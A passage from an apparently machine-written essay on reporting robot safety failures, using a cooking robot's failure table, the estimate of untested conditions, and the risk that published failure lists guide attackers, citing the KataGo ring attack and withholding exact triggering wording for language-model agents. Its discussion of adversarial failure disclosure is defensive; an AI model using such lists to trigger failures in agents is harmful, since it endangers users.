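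| Shelf falls on the pot | 9 | Yes | No | Severe scald | Badly fixed shelf |
| Stove on the ceiling, and similar | 14 | No | Not applicable | None | None known |

A buyer can use this without understanding the statistics. If her stove is three metres from the sink, the first row applies to her, and the failure rate of one in 100,000 does not. For the person who might move the pot stand, the developer should add that the search took, say, six hours to find the failure, and that anyone can reproduce the failure in a minute without tools.

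### False precision

The total of 2 in 10,000 is less precise than it looks. It rests on ten strange meals and two dropped pots, and a different threshold for "too far off" could have made it several times larger or smaller. This is a reason to print the ranges and round the total. But a developer who reports only "below one in 100,000" is also estimating e, because leaving it out treats it as exactly zero. That estimate is more precise than anything in the table and almost certainly wrong.

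The objection is stronger when people compare companies. One maker could sort its meals into 20 broad types and another into 2,000 narrow ones, and the first would appear to have seen nearly everything. Until there are common definitions, the figures are better for tracking one robot over time, using the same types and threshold, than for choosing between makers. An outside evaluator could also set the threshold before seeing the log, so that the developer can't adjust it to get a better result.

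Another risk is that the developer will work on whatever makes the numbers smaller. She could lower e by training the generator on the ten strange meals, but the robot would still drop the pot. If she does this, she has to run the robot in the scenarios the wider generator produces and collect a new log to estimate e again.

### Helping attackers

People could also use a list of untested conditions and known failures as instructions for making the agent fail, as they used the adversary's game records to learn the ring attack on KataGo. For example, a tenant who read the first row of the failure list would know where to put the pot stand to cause that failure.

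The list carries most of this risk, because the tenant learns nothing useful from e, the failure rates or the validity ratio. The developer can give the full list to a regulator or outside evaluator and publish a shorter one until she has repaired the robot. Security researchers often do the same, telling the maker about a flaw first and the public after a repair. With a language-model agent, she might publish the kind of failure and its severity but hold back the exact wording that causes it.

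She can't hide the distant stove in this way, because buyers with large kitchens need to know about it, and any warning clear enough to protect them will also help the tenant. Publishing is still the better choice here, because the tenant could find the trick in an afternoon by moving things around his own kitchen, and a family without the warning would discover it only when the pot fell. She would have a better case for keeping the details private until she had a defence if the attack were hard to discover and few innocent people were likely to stumble on it, as with the ring attack in Go.
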